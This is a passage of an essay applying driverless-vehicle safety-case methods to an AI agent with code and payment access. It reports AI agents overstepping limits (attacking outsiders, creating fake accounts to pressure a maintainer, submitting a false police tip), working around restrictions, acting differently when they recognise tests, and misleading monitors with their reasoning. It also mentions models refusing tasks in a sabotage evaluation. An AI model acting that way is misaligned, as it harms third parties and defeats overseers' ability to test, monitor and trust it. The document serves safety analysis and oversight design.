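An agent's permissions can interact in ways that a vehicle's permitted roads do not. If one of the twelve repositories contains the program that enforces the €5,000 limit, an agent allowed to edit that code can raise its own limit, as if a taxi's planner could rewrite its checker. The boundary therefore has to exclude the code for payments, access rights and monitoring, and any shared software it relies on. The hazard analysis should also cover deliberate concealment, since case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog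 include agents that alter records or hide a code change.

### Undoing actions and halting safely

An agent's fallback depends on which of its actions the company can undo. The company can restore the earlier version of a file with one command, but it needs the recipient's cooperation to get a payment back, and nobody can take back a leaked customer database.

Delay makes some actions reversible. If the bank holds every payment for a day, staff can cancel it during that day. Suppose the agent starts paying fraudulent invoices up to its daily limit, and staff notice after *d* days. The loss is:

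€20,000 × (*d* − 1)

The most that can be lost in three days is €40,000. Like a stopping distance, this limit applies however badly the model behaves, provided the payment limits and the hold work. Code has no equivalent limit, because a one-line change can expose every customer's records. A person should therefore approve each change before it goes live.

Halting an agent that processes invoices is fairly safe, since the usual penalty is a late fee. Halting one in the middle of a database update can be dangerous, because half the records may be left in the old format. An agent that stops after sending a payment but before recording it may pay again when it restarts. The fallback should therefore be a short conventional program that revokes the agent's permission to make payments, completes or reverses any half-finished operation, discards unapproved code changes and alerts a named employee.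 This is close to the Simplex architecture, where the program would be the verified controller.

### What a monitor can measure

The taxi's checker compares distances and speeds with a formula. A program can check an invoice against the company's records in much the same way, comparing the amount with the purchase order, the bank account with the supplier's file, and the goods with the warehouse log. These comparisons are exact, and they are independent of the agent as long as it cannot edit the records.

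Code is harder to check. A program can detect which files changed and whether the tests still pass, but no measurement shows that a change is harmless. A second AI model could review the change, but both models may miss the same problems, and the earlier calculation for planners and monitors showed that shared failures quickly cancel the benefit of a second check.

An AI monitor may also accept an agent's faulty explanation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic, whose model Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a security test. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the attack, because the model's faulty reasoning made it look justified. An agent's stated reasons should therefore count as grounds for raising an alarm, but never for cancelling one.

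Some warning signs for AI agents are almost as concrete as distance is for vehicles. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access and for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Internet access is easy to define, but deciding what counts as "aggressive" requires judgement, so the developer should measure the classifier's errors separately for each.

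### Sampling tasks and counting exposure

A van scenario has a handful of parameters, and road observations show how often each value occurs. An agent's task arrives as text, along with files, web pages and the results of earlier steps, and nobody can define a range of values for text. In AISI's test of eight models, which Järviniemi and colleagues describe, an automated pipeline wrote 100 scenarios and an AI model simulated the surroundings. The results are useful for comparing models, but they do not predict how often incidents will happen in deployment, because nobody knows how often real tasks resemble the scenarios. Without those frequencies, the weights for importance sampling cannot be calculated.

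When an agent has a narrow task, such as paying invoices, a company can use its records to estimate how often risky cases arise. Suppose one invoice in 500 is fraudulent and the agent makes no other costly mistakes. To keep costly mistakes to one in 10,000 invoices, the agent may pay at most 5% of the fraudulent ones. The company can test this by planting false invoices that lead to its own bank account. However, past fraud rates may be far too low to predict future fraud, because a fraudster who finds wording that the agent accepts will use it again. Driverless taxis don't have this problem with pedestrians, who don't search for the type of van that confuses the taxi.

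Counting tasks is also less informative than counting miles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems. The company first found three cases among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the model might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It then found a fourth and scanned 481 million transcripts without finding any others as severe, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts were flagged for signs of internet access. A more useful unit is the opportunity for harm, such as a fraudulent invoice or a task that the agent cannot finish within its permissions.

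Even with the right unit, the evidence accumulates slowly. By the rule of three, the top claim needs 30,000 tasks without an irreversible loss. At 2,500 tasks a month, that takes a year, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then.

### What a new model inherits

The payment limits, the one-day hold and the comparisons with company records do not depend on the model, so most of the evidence for them remains valid after the model is updated. That evidence should be reviewed if the new model is more capable, because a stronger model may get around a limit in a way the old one never found.

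Evidence about behaviour has to be gathered again for each new model. AISI gave each model it tested a simulated security challenge with a specified target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty in carrying out the attack, while Opus 5's mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm. A score of zero that depends on practical obstacles may not last once the model becomes more capable, so the safety case should record why a model refrained as well as how often.

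Evidence from one use of a model doesn't always apply to another. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots. The company deploying an agent therefore has to test it with its actual tools, and the company's contract should stop the supplier from changing the model without notice.

The case now looks like this in outline.

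| Part | Content for the code-and-invoices agent |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Within its boundary, the agent causes an irreversible loss in fewer than one task in 10,000 |
| Boundary | Twelve repositories, none with payment, access or monitoring code; known suppliers only; €5,000 per payment and €20,000 a day; no other internet access |
| Fallback | Withdraw payment rights, complete or reverse open operations, discard unapproved changes, alert a named employee |
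| First indicator | Planted false invoices that the agent tries to pay; investigate at 10 or more out of 100 a month |
| Second indicator | Refused actions after which the agent tries another route instead of stopping; investigate above 1 in 100 |

The first indicator raises a false alarm in about 3% of months if the agent pays exactly 5% of false invoices, and a correct alarm in about 94% of months if it pays 15%. The second indicator needs no planted invoices, and two sets of incidents from 2026 show why the safety case should include it.

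### A boundary that nobody had written down

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines a security test that went wrong in July. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general releases. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

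In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no harm. The first warning was something staff could measure. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

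Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and had not thought it necessary to forbid social engineering. AISI assumed that a well-trained model would infer that limit. A safety case for a driverless taxi could not rely on such an assumption, because the operational design domain (ODD) has to be explicit before anyone can check that the vehicle stays inside it.

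Stating a limit in writing makes an agent more likely to respect it, but not reliably enough. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation and edited the summary that the model works from when its history grows too long, inserting up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 statements, and in three of 25 when the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". With so few runs, the true rate for that last version could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Instructions usually reach a model through the user's or developer's prompt, where they might work better, but a payment limit that failed even 3% of the time would be too unreliable to use.

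Asking the model what it would be wrong to do is an easy way to gather evidence, but the same experiment undermines that evidence. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, yet its attack rate did not fall. The driving model Alpamayo-1.5 had a similar fault when it detected obstacles and still planned to drive into them.

### A list of prohibitions with a gap

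Three months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions".

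An ODD avoids this kind of gap because it lists where a vehicle may drive and rules out everywhere else. Anthropic's instructions listed only what the model must not do, so everything else was allowed on any page it encountered. For the invoice agent, "pay only these suppliers" is a much safer instruction than "never pay a suspicious supplier".

Most of the other cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that this is when the model cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. AISI's unsolvable challenge put its agents in the same position. In ISO 21448's terms, a blocked task is a triggering condition. The company should therefore test the agent on many blocked tasks, such as an invoice without a purchase order, even if they are rare in ordinary work.

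The police learned of the tip from Anthropic 81 days after the model sent it. If the invoice agent went wrong and nobody noticed for that long, the loss could reach €1.6 million, even with the daily limit and the one-day hold. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that outsiders cannot tell how common such actions are, because the report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Waymo similarly limited freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

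### Tests that a model recognises

A learned planner can overfit to a simulator, but an agent can also infer that it is being tested. In AISI's test, Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned much more often in their reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

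The difference could be large. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in a tenth of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 1%. If it never mistakes real work for a test, it fails there 10% of the time, and running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise without moving it closer to 10%.

The developer could count only the runs in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test, but that leaves less evidence. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which would put its rate of attempts below 1% if the runs were independent. If only 30 of those runs showed no sign of recognition, the upper limit would rise to about 10%. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2% of runs, but when AISI asked afterwards what the task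 was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a simulation. In the replays, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files. AISI catalogued 15 such invalid arguments, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

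Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss GPT-6 Astra's attacks as harmless because the model stated, correctly, in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. They argue that the attacks broke the rules of the task either way and that models also make such statements in real use. They cite an OpenAI figure that this happens in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, the invoice agent would reason that it was in a simulation in about 19 of its 2,500 tasks each month.

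Vehicle developers can avoid much of this problem on a test track by using a soft dummy, which is both realistic and safe to hit. Developers of AI agents have no good equivalent. Internet access made AISI's original test realistic, but it also let the agents reach real people. The simulated replacement was safe, but some models detected that it was a simulation.

Planted invoices come closer to a test track, because they arrive in the real queue and no money leaves the company if the agent approves one. However, the agent could still guess that it is being tested. The company receives about four genuine frauds a month, so if it planted 100 a month, an agent that assumed every false invoice was a test would be right 96% of the time. Planting only four a month would make that guess much less reliable, but collecting 100 results would take about two years.

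Refusals also complicate the evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding assistants would sabotage the work they were given. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the models frequently refused tasks, and a refused task shows little about how the model would have done the work.

### Does the template survive?

Feakins and colleagues think the older methods can carry over to frontier AI if developers use them from the start. They compare the safety levels that AI companies set for themselves with the integrity levels in standards such as ISO 26262, and recommend hazard logs and a named owner for each remaining risk. They accept that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Developers of driverless taxis, by contrast, can already work towards UN Regulation No. 185.

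AISI's findings support the emphasis on development. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Their evidence is indirect, because they lack details of the training. If they are right, the hazard arises during training, so a safety case that begins with release tests would address it too late.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That answers only part of the objection. Leveson warned about confirmation bias in industries with long experience of safety cases, and an AI company under pressure to release a model has at least as much reason to look for favourable evidence.

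Open-ended tasks are a more fundamental difficulty. Engineers can apply STPA hazard analysis to "pay this invoice", but not to every command that an agent might write to achieve a broad goal. Strategic behaviour also makes a checker's measured miss rate unreliable. A checker that misses one bad payment in 1,000 at random could miss nearly all of them if a fraudster or the agent itself searches for payments that the checker fails to catch.

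Both objections weaken as the boundary gets narrower. For the invoice agent, most of the argument about payments rests on limits, delays and exact comparisons, which would hold even if the model behaved as recklessly as Mythos 5. The argument about code is weaker because it depends on human reviewers. For an agent with open internet access and a goal such as "grow the business", nobody could complete the boundary or fallback rows of the table, and the claim would rest almost entirely on behavioural tests that the model may recognise as tests.

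The two also differ in severity. The company can estimate its worst payment loss and decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues observe that an existential catastrophe would appear to have infinite severity, so even if a model had only a negligible chance of causing one, multiplying severity by probability would give no usable measure of risk. They suggest applying the ALARP principle to such risks. But for frontier models, there is no human record comparable to the collision rate for taxis from which to set a fixed upper limit.
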